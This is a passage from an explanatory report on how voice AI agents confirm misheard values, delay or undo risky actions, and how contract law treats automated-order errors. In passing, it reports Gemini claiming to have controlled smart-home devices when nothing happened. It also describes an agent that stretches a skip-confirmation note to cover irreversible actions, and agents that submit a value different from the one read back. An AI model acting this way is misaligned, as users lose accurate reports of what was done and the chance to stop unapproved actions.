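One proposed solution is to set an appropriate penalty for asking questions. Answering "Fifteen or fifty?" takes a few seconds, while a parcel sent to the wrong address can take days to sort out. In the simulation, raising the penalty, κ, from 0.1 to 1 reduced the share of cases in which the tuned layer asked from 66.8% to 41.3%, but wrong actions rose from 0.7% to 2.9%. Developers can choose how to balance questions against wrong actions, but they can't reduce both without better information about what the user said.

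The argument is sound for a single question, but it treats every question as equally annoying, and the fifth question in a call probably annoys the user more than the first. Quartet partly accounted for this by tracking the conversation. If the user kept rejecting its guesses, it stopped asking for confirmation and tried to find the underlying problem, or gave up. Latif and colleagues assumed a fixed penalty for each question and didn't test with real users, so their results don't show how many questions people will tolerate.

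Evaluators disagree about which questions are unnecessary. Singh and colleagues scored agents on how well they avoided needless confirmations. In the phone company conversations, human scores were two to four times as high as those from AI judges, which penalized extra questions more heavily. People also disagreed with one another. In one group of these conversations, three annotators gave average scores of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.83.

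Too many questions can also make each one less useful. Someone who has said "yes" to nine correct read-backs may say it to the tenth without listening. That lowers r, the chance of being right after asking.

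## Confirmation and read-back

Once an agent has decided to check what it heard, it has these main options for the parcel to 15 Oak Street.

| Check | Example | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "I'm sending it to 15 Oak Street. Is that right?" | Wrong values that the user can hear | The user agrees without listening, or the recognizer mishears the answer |
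| Implicit confirmation | "What time should we collect the parcel for 15 Oak Street?" | Errors that the user notices and bothers to correct | Users let many errors pass |
| Targeted question | "Is that one five or five zero?" | Doubt between known alternatives | The right value may be neither |
| Spelling | "Could you spell the street name?" | Unusual names and email addresses | Many letters sound alike |
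| Screen or text message | The address appears with a button to approve it | Differences that nobody can hear, such as "Jon" and "John" | The user is driving, has no screen or doesn't look |

Implicit confirmation takes almost no extra time because it is part of a question the agent had to ask anyway. The other checks add at least one step. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of voice applications, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a conversation. It advises confirming related items together. This is faster, but the user may say "yes" to the whole group after listening to only one item.

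A targeted question is usually quicker than asking the user to repeat the whole request. Ivry and colleagues suggest "What is the street number?" for an agent that has missed the number, though they haven't tested whether it works better. When two values sound alike, asking "Fifteen or fifty?" makes the user answer with one of the words that were hard to tell apart. "One five or five zero?" encourages an answer that is easier to recognize.

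### How people respond to a wrong confirmation

A caller to a Dutch train timetable service wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller's answer had to correct the destination as well as name a day. The system later proposed Utrecht and Zutphen.

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues studied 120 calls to two voice systems. One system relied mainly on implicit confirmation, and the other used only explicit confirmation. Twenty people used both systems.

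| User's reply | Explicit, value right | Explicit, value wrong | Implicit, value right | Implicit, value wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contained "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a value | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |

When a yes-or-no question contained an error, only 56.6% of replies included a "no". Many callers gave the right value instead. A few said "yes" to the part that was right, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". An agent that listens only for "no" will miss many objections.

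The absence of a "yes" was a much better warning sign. After explicit questions, 94% of the errors drew a reply without a "yes", and 88% of the replies without a "yes" followed an error. A machine-learning program that combined several such signs classified 97% of the exchanges correctly, compared with 68% for always guessing that nothing was wrong. People had labeled the replies by hand, so this is close to a best case. A related program that worked from the recognizer's output reached 90%.

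Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions when the replies suggest a problem. That suits a timetable service, where a mistake means the caller has to answer another question. An agent that places orders would need to switch to explicit questions before it acts.

Their figures probably overstate users' vigilance, because the main analysis leaves out 44 exchanges, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong value. Bohus found many more uncorrected errors in calls to the conference room system described earlier. The last column in this table is calculated from his counts.

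| How the system mentioned the value | Values that were wrong | Wrong values not corrected in the next reply | Share wrong among all uncorrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 of 1,438 | 10% | 2% |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 of 783 | 52% | 18% |
| In passing, as part of another message | 457 of 3,182 | 70% | 11% |

When users did not object to an implicit confirmation, the system treated this as agreement and raised its confidence in the value to 95%, but only about 82% of the values that users left uncorrected were right.

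Users corrected 49 of the 118 missed errors later in the call, and 47 of those 49 would have prevented them from getting the room they needed. They often ignored errors that didn't matter, such as an unwanted whiteboard, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the missed errors. But they never corrected 14 errors that did matter, and a late correction is less useful if the agent has already sent a message.

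The recognizer also made users' answers harder to use. When the value being confirmed was right, 94% of replies contained a "yes", but only 87% of the transcripts did. When the value was wrong, 72% of replies contained a "no", compared with 61% of transcripts. The recognizer transcribed one user's "yes until noon" as "guest until one".

In these figures, much depends on what the agent does with an unclear answer. If the room system had acted only on a recognized "yes" to an explicit question, it would have accepted about 1,000 right values and only about three wrong ones, but would have had to ask again about 13% of the right values. If it had acted unless it recognized a "no", it would have accepted 39% of the wrong values, except where it noticed a correction. An agent should therefore never treat an unclear answer as a "yes" when the action is hard to reverse. This rule still assumes that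 the user is answering the agent, which the couple in Portland weren't.

### Asking again or changing the question

Sometimes the system can't interpret the user at all, so it has no value to confirm. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005), Bohus and Rudnicky compared ten ways to recover. Whenever the conference room system failed to understand a user in the main test group, it picked one of the ten at random, and they checked whether the system understood the next reply.

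| What the system did | Next reply understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64% |
| Gave a full help message | 59% |
| Briefly suggested possible answers | 57% |
| Repeated its question | 49% |
| Asked the user to rephrase | 49% |
| Asked the user to repeat | 34% |
| Stayed silent | 31% |

The differences among the top three could be due to chance, but all three did better than asking the user to repeat. The help messages would probably have less of an advantage today, because many users had said things outside the system's fixed grammar, such as "erase reservation" instead of "cancel reservation", which a modern language model would understand. But speech recognition caused 62% of the failures, and asking a different question helps with those because the user answers in different words.

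An agent that can't make out a street number could ask for the postal code or ask which saved address the user means. This doesn't work for every value. An agent sending a parcel to a new address, for example, will eventually need the street number.

Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated that misunderstanding a user hurt the chance of a successful booking about 2.2 times as much as failing to understand them. This supports asking the user a question, even a poor one, rather than guessing.

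Mercury, a flight reservation system at MIT, had persistent trouble with city names. *Error Detection and Recovery in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Filisko and Seneff, 2004) describes a caller who asked to fly to Austin. The system recognized "Austin" as "Boston", the caller's home city, and reported no flights from Boston to Boston. When a caller had apparently repeated or changed a city twice in a row, Mercury stopped accepting speech and prompted the caller to spell the name on the telephone keypad.

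Callers tried to enter a city or airport name on the keypad after only 88 of 172 requests. They let the system time out 50 times and hung up 34 times. Only 61 of the 88 attempts produced a valid name, so about 35% of the requests led to a usable answer. The researchers couldn't ask callers why. Many had probably repeated themselves several times by then, so an earlier request might have worked better. Typing a date as four digits seemed to come more naturally than entering a name.

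Filisko and Seneff then tested a spoken alternative in which the user says the name and spells it, as in "Boston, B-O-S-T-O-N". They used a speech synthesizer to continue 97 of the troubled conversations, and the system identified the right city in 86 of them. The system compared the spelling with a list of about 17,000 US place names and allowed for small errors, so it could turn "T-E-N-V-E-R" into Denver. The synthesized replies were always cooperative and never showed frustration. Their follow-up, *Developing City Name Acquisition Strategies in Spoken Dialogue Systems Via User Simulation* (2005), also relied on a simulated user.

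Callers spell in different ways, such as abbreviating "Saint" to "S-T", saying "B as in boy" or including the word "space". The English names of the letters B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z are also easy to confuse because they share a vowel. A system can correct such errors in a city name by checking it against a list of known names, but there is no complete list of email addresses.

### Current agents and exact values

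*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of these techniques. In each of its 200 main tasks, an agent calls a customer to collect one missing piece of information, such as a phone number, and must enter it in a database with an exact match. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty lies in capturing the spoken value and correcting mistakes.

Ray and Barres tested three companies' speech-native models, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at two levels of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task with ordinary audio, with heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts. A task counted as a robust success only if the agent got the value right all three times.

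The default instructions specified that the value had to be exact and let the agents decide when to check it. The agents achieved robust success on 14% to 41% of tasks. The first version of the value was wrong 69% of the time for GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning, 65% for Gemini and 42% for Grok.

Checking often failed to fix the mistake. After checking a wrong value, GPT-Realtime-2 ended up with the right one 27% of the time, Gemini 37% and Grok 24%. The agents often insisted on the wrong value or invented a new one.

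| What the agent did after getting a value wrong | Ended with the right value |
|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents chose when to check, so the checks may not have caused the difference. Grok checked nearly every value and repaired the smallest share of its errors, yet it had the highest overall success because it recognized more values correctly in the first place.

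Ray and Barres then gave the agents a fixed procedure: ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct it, get confirmation, and only then submit it. This raised robust success by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Even so, robust success reached only 37% to 54%.

The three-condition test is strict. With ordinary audio alone, the procedure raised the average success rate from about 54% to 79%. But succeeding at a task once didn't guarantee succeeding at it again. GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning followed the procedure in three runs with ordinary audio and succeeded on 75% to 77% of tasks in each run, but it succeeded on only 103 of the 200 tasks in all three.

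More reasoning didn't reliably help either. It raised GPT-Realtime-2's robust success from 15.0% to 20.0% when the agent chose its own approach, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% when the agent followed the fixed procedure.

The type of value made an enormous difference. These are some of the robust success rates across all the agents, without the fixed procedure:

| Type of value | Robust success |
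|---|---|
| Date | 60% |
| Phone number | 47% |
| Time | 43% |
| Person's name | 30% |
| Address | 10% |
| Email address | 8% |
| Medication | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow strict formats, which narrows the possible transcriptions. Medication names come from a known list, but the agents didn't have it. A pharmacy could give its agent the list, though similar drug names might still cause confusion.

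Errors also accumulate when a call involves several values. With three values per call, the agents got 75% of the individual values right but completed only 53% of the calls. In a separate comparison that used the fixed procedure throughout, Ray and Barres had the software check each value before the agent moved on and let the agent retry any that were wrong. The share of calls with every value right rose from 64% to 82%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of retrying.

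This works for an account number that the company can look up, but it would rarely catch a wrong street number.

The simulated callers were easier to deal with than real ones in some ways. They spelled accurately, corrected every faulty read-back they were asked about, and never misheard the agent, because the test didn't require them to recognize its speech. Between 2% and 4% of the agents' utterances contained a clear speech defect, such as a missing word, that could have confused a person.

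### Read-back in aviation and medicine

Pilots read important instructions back to air traffic controllers, who listen for mistakes. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* cites a US air traffic rule that requires a repeat when a read-back is unintelligible. A voice agent following an equivalent rule would ask again whenever the user's reply is unclear, and Bohus's figures also support doing this.

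Pilots and controllers also say many numbers digit by digit. "One five" and "five zero" differ in both words, so they are harder to confuse than "fifteen" and "fifty". A voice agent can say both forms, as in "fifteen, one five". This takes about a second and helps the user notice an error in a noisy room. The agent can also replace letters with words such as "Bravo" and "Delta".

Hospitals use a similar practice called closed-loop communication, in which the person receiving a spoken order repeats it and the person who gave it confirms. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* examined emergency treatment of trauma patients. Staff closed the loop for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 orders for blood. The study was prompted by an incident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken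 order. That order may have been heard correctly, but a read-back can also expose a missing detail.

*Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey in which 92 hospital staff rated statements about read-backs. The typical doctor or nurse agreed that read-backs reduce errors and that lack of time was a significant barrier to using them. Nurses felt most strongly about the lack of time. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors read-backs prevent.

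Developers can make software read back every order, whereas busy hospital staff may skip some. It is harder to ensure that the listener checks what is read back. An air traffic controller is trained to listen for a wrong altitude, but a customer with a crying child may say "yes" just to end the call.

### How a confirmed action can still be wrong

People may agree out of habit, though none of these studies measured how often. Asking for fewer confirmations should help, and so should putting the doubtful value at the end of a short question. *EVA-Bench* points out that callers can't skim or reread a spoken summary, so a long one is harder to check.

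A read-back can also sound right when the value is wrong. If the agent asks "Is that John?", a customer named Jon will say yes. The agent has to spell the name aloud or show it on a screen. The same applies to the underscore in `final_report.pdf`, which many people wouldn't mention when saying the file name.

People may still miss errors shown on a screen. Participants in Kuhn and colleagues' study removed only about half the errors from the transcripts they read. A confirmation text will also go to a stranger if the agent misheard the phone number. The user needs a way to fix errors without speaking, which the McDonald's customers lacked.

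The most avoidable failure occurs when the agent reads back one value and submits another. A language model usually writes its spoken question and its tool call separately. It can ask about "fifteen Oak Street", receive a genuine "yes", and then produce this:

`create_delivery(street_number=50, street="Oak Street")`

Developers can prevent this by building the question from the pending tool call. The model proposes the call, and ordinary software holds it. The software inserts the call's arguments into a fixed sentence, here "Send the package to five zero Oak Street?", and runs the call only after a clear "yes". If the model changes any argument, the software discards the earlier approval and asks again. The user therefore hears the value the system will use, even if it differs from the transcript. This also works for speech-native models. A synthesizer could still drop a digit, so showing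 long codes on a screen is safer.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes part of such a system for text agents. When a user types "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", the agent prepares a payment, which a separate program inspects. The program first blocks the payment because two employees match the name and the reason is missing. Once the agent has identified the employee, another check searches the conversation for explicit approval and blocks the payment if it finds none.

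A voice agent that checks the transcript for the user's approval would be vulnerable to recognition errors, since another word misheard as "yes" looks like approval. If the check searches the whole conversation, it could also find a "yes" that the user gave before an amount in the request changed. Tying each approval to one exact tool call avoids the second problem.

An agent can also extend permission to skip confirmation from one action to others. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks a text agent to delete a harmless file they had added that morning and tells it not to bother checking. The agent saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". In ten runs without this note, an agent facing a riskier request never acted unsafely. A voice agent should store such a preference only for the action the user was talking about, because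 skipping confirmation also removes the user's chance to catch a misheard word.

### Messages, purchases and doors

Businesses already require spoken confirmation for some actions. Xu and colleagues describe customer service agents from Yuma Voice AI that get the caller's verbal agreement before changing an address, canceling an order or issuing a refund.

A rule that requires an agent to confirm before acting should also specify what the question must contain. In Portland, Alexa's last question gave only a contact's name, so even someone listening might not have realized that Alexa was about to send a recording. A better question would name the action, the recipient and the content. If the user has contacts called John and Jon, it should also include a surname.

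For a purchase, the agent should state the item, the quantity and the total price. The total gives the user a second chance to notice a misheard quantity, since nine sweet teas cost much more than one.

Unlocking a door requires more than a spoken "yes", because a burglar can say that too. Some voice assistants ask for a spoken PIN before they unlock a door or place an order. A random four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the PIN, so a conversation the assistant overhears is very unlikely to supply it. But the agents in Bhosale and colleagues' tests misheard about one in six credentials, so the owner may have to repeat the PIN, perhaps within earshot of a neighbor. A correct PIN also doesn't show that the agent heard the rest of the request correctly, such as whether the order was for one tea or nine.

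## Delaying, checking and undoing actions

A misheard word has no effect outside the conversation until the agent acts on it, so a voice agent can prevent some unintended actions by acting later. It can limit the damage from others by checking the result and offering a way to cancel. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where an interpretation stops being provisional. For example, the agent can freely replace one house number with another until the number becomes part of a stored record, a plan or a request that other software may run.

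A simple agent commits to an action as soon as its endpointing program decides that the speaker has finished. But a person who goes silent may only be pausing. The right wait also depends on the action. A weather lookup can start before the person has finished, while a payment may need to wait until well after. Endpointing and commitment should therefore be separate decisions.

### "Fifty, sorry, fifteen"

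Suppose a user says, "Send a package to Oak Street, number fifty, sorry, fifteen." The words up to "fifty" already form a complete request, so an agent can place the order before it receives the correction. The times in this table are made up.

| Time | The user | Agent that acts early | Agent that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | finishes saying "fifty" | Orders delivery to number 50 | Drafts an order for number 50 |
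| 3.0 s | finishes saying "sorry, fifteen" | Has to cancel and order again | Changes the draft to number 15 |
| 3.7 s | has been silent for 0.7 s | | Orders delivery to number 15 |

Ivry and colleagues would count the early order as a violation even if the agent canceled it. But waiting for silence isn't always enough. If the user pauses for a second after "fifty" before noticing the slip, both agents will send the parcel to number 50. An agent that kept the order pending for a few more seconds could still change it.

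*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tests how agents handle corrections like this one. It has 100 recordings of 12 people speaking with natural pauses and hesitations, and 21 of the 100 scenarios include a self-correction. The tools were simulated, and a system passed only if it made exactly the expected tool calls with every argument correct.

| System | Passed, all scenarios | Passed, self-corrections | Called a tool before the user finished |
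|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35.3% | 23.2% |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45% | 17.6% | – |

The self-correction scores all match fractions of 17, which suggests that the test used 17 recordings and that each one changes a score by about six percentage points. The two Gemini versions' scores differ by only two recordings. Companies have released newer models since. Still, every system tested failed at least two in five of these requests.

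Delaying a tool call doesn't help if the speech recognizer finalizes its transcript before the user makes a correction. In one recording, the user asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes it to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called a tool 2.3 seconds before the user finished, and its flight search used Rome. The cascade, which passes Whisper's transcript to a language model, waited until 1.8 seconds after the user finished, but its search also used Rome. Lin and colleagues explain that Whisper had finalized its transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the word "Milan".

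### Starting lookups while the user is talking

Developers start tools early to shorten the silence before the agent answers. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a Samsung phone assistant that begins web searches from partial transcripts. The median wait for a spoken reply fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

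In *Heartbeat Thinking*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a language model reason and call tools repeatedly while the user spoke. A second model then checked this work against the full request. On the recordings from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the final answer began 4.39 seconds after the user stopped speaking, 45.7% sooner than with the fastest conventional cascade they tested.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Heard Enough to Act*, trained a model to call a tool as soon as the user has said enough. Its correct calls started an average of 1.8 to 2.0 seconds earlier than a cascade's would have, but only about half of them came before the end of the user's turn. Of the turns on which one version of the model made a call, 59% didn't need one. Waiting didn't prevent unnecessary calls, since about two-thirds of the turns on which the cascade made a call didn't need one. But the cascade made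 a call on 89% of the turns that needed one, compared with about 59% for the model.

Such error rates are tolerable only if a wrong call does no harm. Jung and colleagues tested the assistant on 24 difficult requests in which the user corrected themselves, withdrew a request or changed the subject. It started 21 early searches and used none of them. It changed no alarms or calendar entries, because the developers had allowed only searches to run early.

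An agent can discard a wrong lookup result because a lookup, unlike a payment or message, normally changes nothing outside the agent. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to text agents. A weaker model reads and searches freely, and a stronger model reviews its progress before any step that changes data.

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, describe a way for voice agents to delay unsafe actions. Developers label each tool as safe or unsafe to run early. The language model can prepare an unsafe call while the user is talking, but separate software holds it until the full request has arrived and the model has stopped editing its plan. Each call has a number, so if the user changes "fifty" to "fifteen", the model replaces the old call by writing a new one with the same number. With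 commercial models, the whole system ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as a conventional one, with a small loss of accuracy.

Early lookups can still cause problems. In 4.0% of the recordings, Zhang and colleagues' system gave an answer based on wrong or outdated results, even though its tool calls had the right arguments. For example, an agent could look up the price of a flight to Rome and quote it for a flight to Milan. When the user corrects a word, the software should discard every result that depended on it. Hooper and colleagues' system discards an outdated result only if the language model hasn't received it yet. Some lookups also have side effects. For instance, several searches with a misheard passcode might lock the customer's account.

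### How long to hold a risky action

Latif and colleagues simulated requests that each lasted two seconds, 15% of which contained a self-correction. They compared four rules for when to commit.

| When the agent commits | High-risk requests with a correction where it acted on the old words | Average time to commit |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it can | 38.6% | 0.92 s |
| After the full request if the action is high-risk, otherwise as soon as it can | 2.4% | 1.36 s |
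| When the tuned decision layer estimates that the sentence is finished | 6.1% | 1.81 s |
| Always after the full request | 2.4% | 2.00 s |

Waiting only before high-risk actions added an average of 0.44 seconds per request. Since 40% of the requests were high-risk, each of those must have waited about 1.1 seconds longer, a short delay for avoiding a wrong payment. But the rates of corrections and the agent's ability to detect them are assumptions, and nobody has repeated the test on recorded speech. A real system can wait and still miss a correction, as the cascade that searched for flights to Rome did.

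In principle, an agent should keep listening as long as the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for the delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next 0.4 seconds will contain a correction. With the values used earlier (a gain of 1 for a right action and a loss of 10 for a wrong high-risk one), the expected benefit of waiting is 0.01 × (1 + 10) = 0.11. The penalty for the delay is only 0.05 in the simulation, so the agent should wait. For a low-risk action, where the loss from a mistake is only 1, the expected benefit is 0.01 × (1 + 1) = 0.02, so the agent should act. Estimating the chance of a correction from a half-finished sentence is difficult, and Latif and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

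Some actions, such as a parcel order, take time to become final. Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, start such actions early and reconsider them at the last moment when canceling is still possible. Their system starts a tool once three recognition results in a row give the same argument. A small neural network then estimates the probability *p* that the argument is wrong or about to change, and the system applies this rule:

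cancel if *p* × cost of a wrong action > cost of canceling + (1 − *p*) × cost of the lost work

The researchers tested the rule on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which the speaker later makes a correction, with simulated tools.

| Method | A wrong action became final | Average delay for correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of speech | 0.58% | 8.7 s |
| Start early and change the call once the new value arrives | 49.9% | 4.4 s |
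| Start early and also cancel if a change seems likely | 3.15% | 3.7 s |

Canceling the action before the corrected value arrived made a great difference, because waiting for that value often left it too late to cancel.

On the human recordings from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, however, Hu and Wang's method let a wrong action become final in 57% of cases. Waiting for the end of speech also failed, in 40% of cases. In most of the method's failures, the final interpretation of the request was wrong, so waiting longer wouldn't have helped. Delay gives speakers time to correct a slip, but it does little about transcription errors that nobody has noticed, such as a misheard "fifty".

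### From a held call to a verified result

The agent needs other checks for errors that nobody has noticed. While it holds the parcel order, ordinary software can compare the address with the customer's saved addresses and earlier orders. If the customer has sent ten parcels to 15 Oak Street and none to number 50, the agent should ask which one they mean. It shouldn't silently change the number, because this parcel may be for a neighbor.

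A $200 spending limit will stop a $150 payment that the recognizer transcribed as $1,500, but not a $15 payment transcribed as $50. A limit therefore caps the size of a mistake but doesn't catch most small ones. Developers can let the agent retry after a failed check, as in the test of field-by-field checking described earlier, but a retry shouldn't allow the agent to exceed the limit.

The software then holds the call until the user approves it or the waiting period ends. It should give the order a unique number and reuse that number if the network fails and it has to resend the order. The delivery company can then recognize the repeat and avoid sending two parcels.

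After the call runs, the agent should look up the order in the delivery company's system, because a reply of "success" from a tool may only mean that the other system received the request. Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for the full sequence, in which the system carries out an authorized action, observes the new state, compares it with the intended one, repairs any mismatch and tells the user the outcome.

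A problem reported in September 2026 shows why this check is needed. Owners of watches running Google's Wear OS reported that the Gemini assistant claimed to have controlled lights, air conditioners and other devices when nothing had happened. *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google said it had fixed the problem, but that some drivers soon found Gemini would not control their home devices from the car. Horne doesn't give a cause for either problem, and nothing suggests that Gemini misheard anyone. But an agent that announces success without checking would also fail to detect that it had switched off the wrong device, and a person who hears "the heater is off" may leave home without looking.

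Checking the state cannot reveal that the agent misheard the user. If the agent misheard a house number as "fifty", it will find an order for number 50 and conclude that everything went well. Only the user can detect this error, and a reply such as "All done" would hide it. The agent's report should therefore include the value from the saved order, as in "Your parcel is booked to five zero Oak Street."

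### What an undo can repair

The report is most useful if the user can still act on it. Email programs that offer "undo send" usually hold the message for several seconds before sending it, so canceling stops it from being sent. A voice agent can delay messages and payments in the same way. The cancellation period should start when the agent finishes its report, and the user should be able to cancel by voice or by pressing a button. The software must also confirm that a cancellation arrived in time. Hu and Wang count a cancellation only if the tool acknowledges it before the deadline.

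Once an action has taken effect, the agent can only try to reverse it, and some of the harm may remain.

| Action | Possible reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel order | Cancel before collection | A fee or a late parcel |
| Payment | Ask for the money back | Overdraft charges, or a recipient who refuses |
| Message | Delete it | The recipient has already read or copied it |
| Deleted file | Restore a backup | Any work since the backup is gone |
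| Unlocked door | Lock it again | Someone has already come in |
| Emergency call | Tell the operator it was a mistake | Officers have already left other work |

No one can undo a private message once the recipient has read or heard it, or a dose of medicine once a patient has swallowed it. For actions like these, an undo button helps only if the software hasn't yet carried out the action, so the agent also needs the user's explicit confirmation first. Even when an action is fully reversible, the user has to notice the mistake. The couple in Portland didn't know that Alexa was sending a message, so they probably wouldn't have used an undo button.

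### Legal rules on errors in automated orders

If an agent orders fifty boxes instead of fifteen and nobody cancels in time, contract law determines who has to pay. No published court ruling seems to settle whether a speech recognition error counts as the user's own error, so the legal texts and official comments are the best guide. Much depends on whether the seller's agent made the mistake, as at a drive-through, or the customer's own assistant made it while ordering from a shop.

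Most US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 10, which the Arizona Legislature enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

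This right probably doesn't cover misrecognition by a seller's agent. The Act's official comments limit it to errors made by the individual and class an error by the electronic agent as a "system error". A customer who clearly said "fifteen" made no error. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, a court would apply the contract and the general law of mistake. Someone who says "fifty" by accident may therefore have a clearer right under this section than someone who says "fifteen" and is misheard. The misheard customer can still argue that they never agreed to buy fifty boxes, but may need the recording to prove what they said.

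If the parties have agreed that the agent will read back and confirm every order, and the agent fails to do so, a customer who did their part can avoid being bound by an order containing an error that the read-back would have exposed. Offering a read-back also protects the seller, because a customer who had a fair chance to correct their own mistake loses the special right to escape it.

A customer whose own assistant mishears them is in a worse position. Under the Act, an electronic agent is its user's tool, so the order counts as the customer's. In a similar example from the official comments, a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. If the parties haven't agreed on a procedure for catching such changes, the general law of mistake applies to this case too. The shop can point out that it received a normal order and had no reason to doubt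 it.

In the European Union, Article 11(2) of the E-Commerce Directive (2000) requires sellers to give customers effective and accessible technical means of identifying and correcting "input errors" before they place an order. Businesses can agree between themselves to waive this rule, but consumers can't waive it. The Directive doesn't define "input errors". The term might cover only the customer's own mistakes, but a broader reading that includes transcription errors fits the rule's purpose better, because a customer checking an order needs to find a wrong number whoever caused it. A seller's agent that reads the order back and accepts corrections would meet much of the requirement under either reading.

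Article 11(2) doesn't specify what happens to the contract if the seller fails to comply, so that depends on national law. It is unclear whether the Directive covers an order placed with an automated agent over an ordinary phone call, because EU law generally excludes services provided by voice telephone. For many consumer purchases, the separate 14-day right to withdraw from a distance contract is more useful, since the customer doesn't have to prove an error. That right doesn't cover some purchases, such as food that spoils quickly.

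The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), is a template that countries can adopt. Article 7 normally attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. If a customer's assistant orders fifty boxes, the order is therefore the customer's. If a customer speaks to the seller's agent and it accepts an order for fifty, the acceptance is the seller's, but Article 7 doesn't settle whether the customer ordered fifty, because the customer's spoken words are not an action by an automated system.

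Article 8, which countries can leave out, provides a narrow exception. The shop can't rely on the assistant's order if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the customer didn't expect it. An order of fifty sofas for a small apartment might meet the second condition, but fifty boxes probably wouldn't. The first condition is also hard to meet, because people know that voice assistants sometimes mishear numbers.

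The parties can agree on different rules from those in Article 8. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, is working on standard terms for contracts between businesses. The working draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) notes that the institute also adopted model rules for digital assistants in consumer contracts in 2025.
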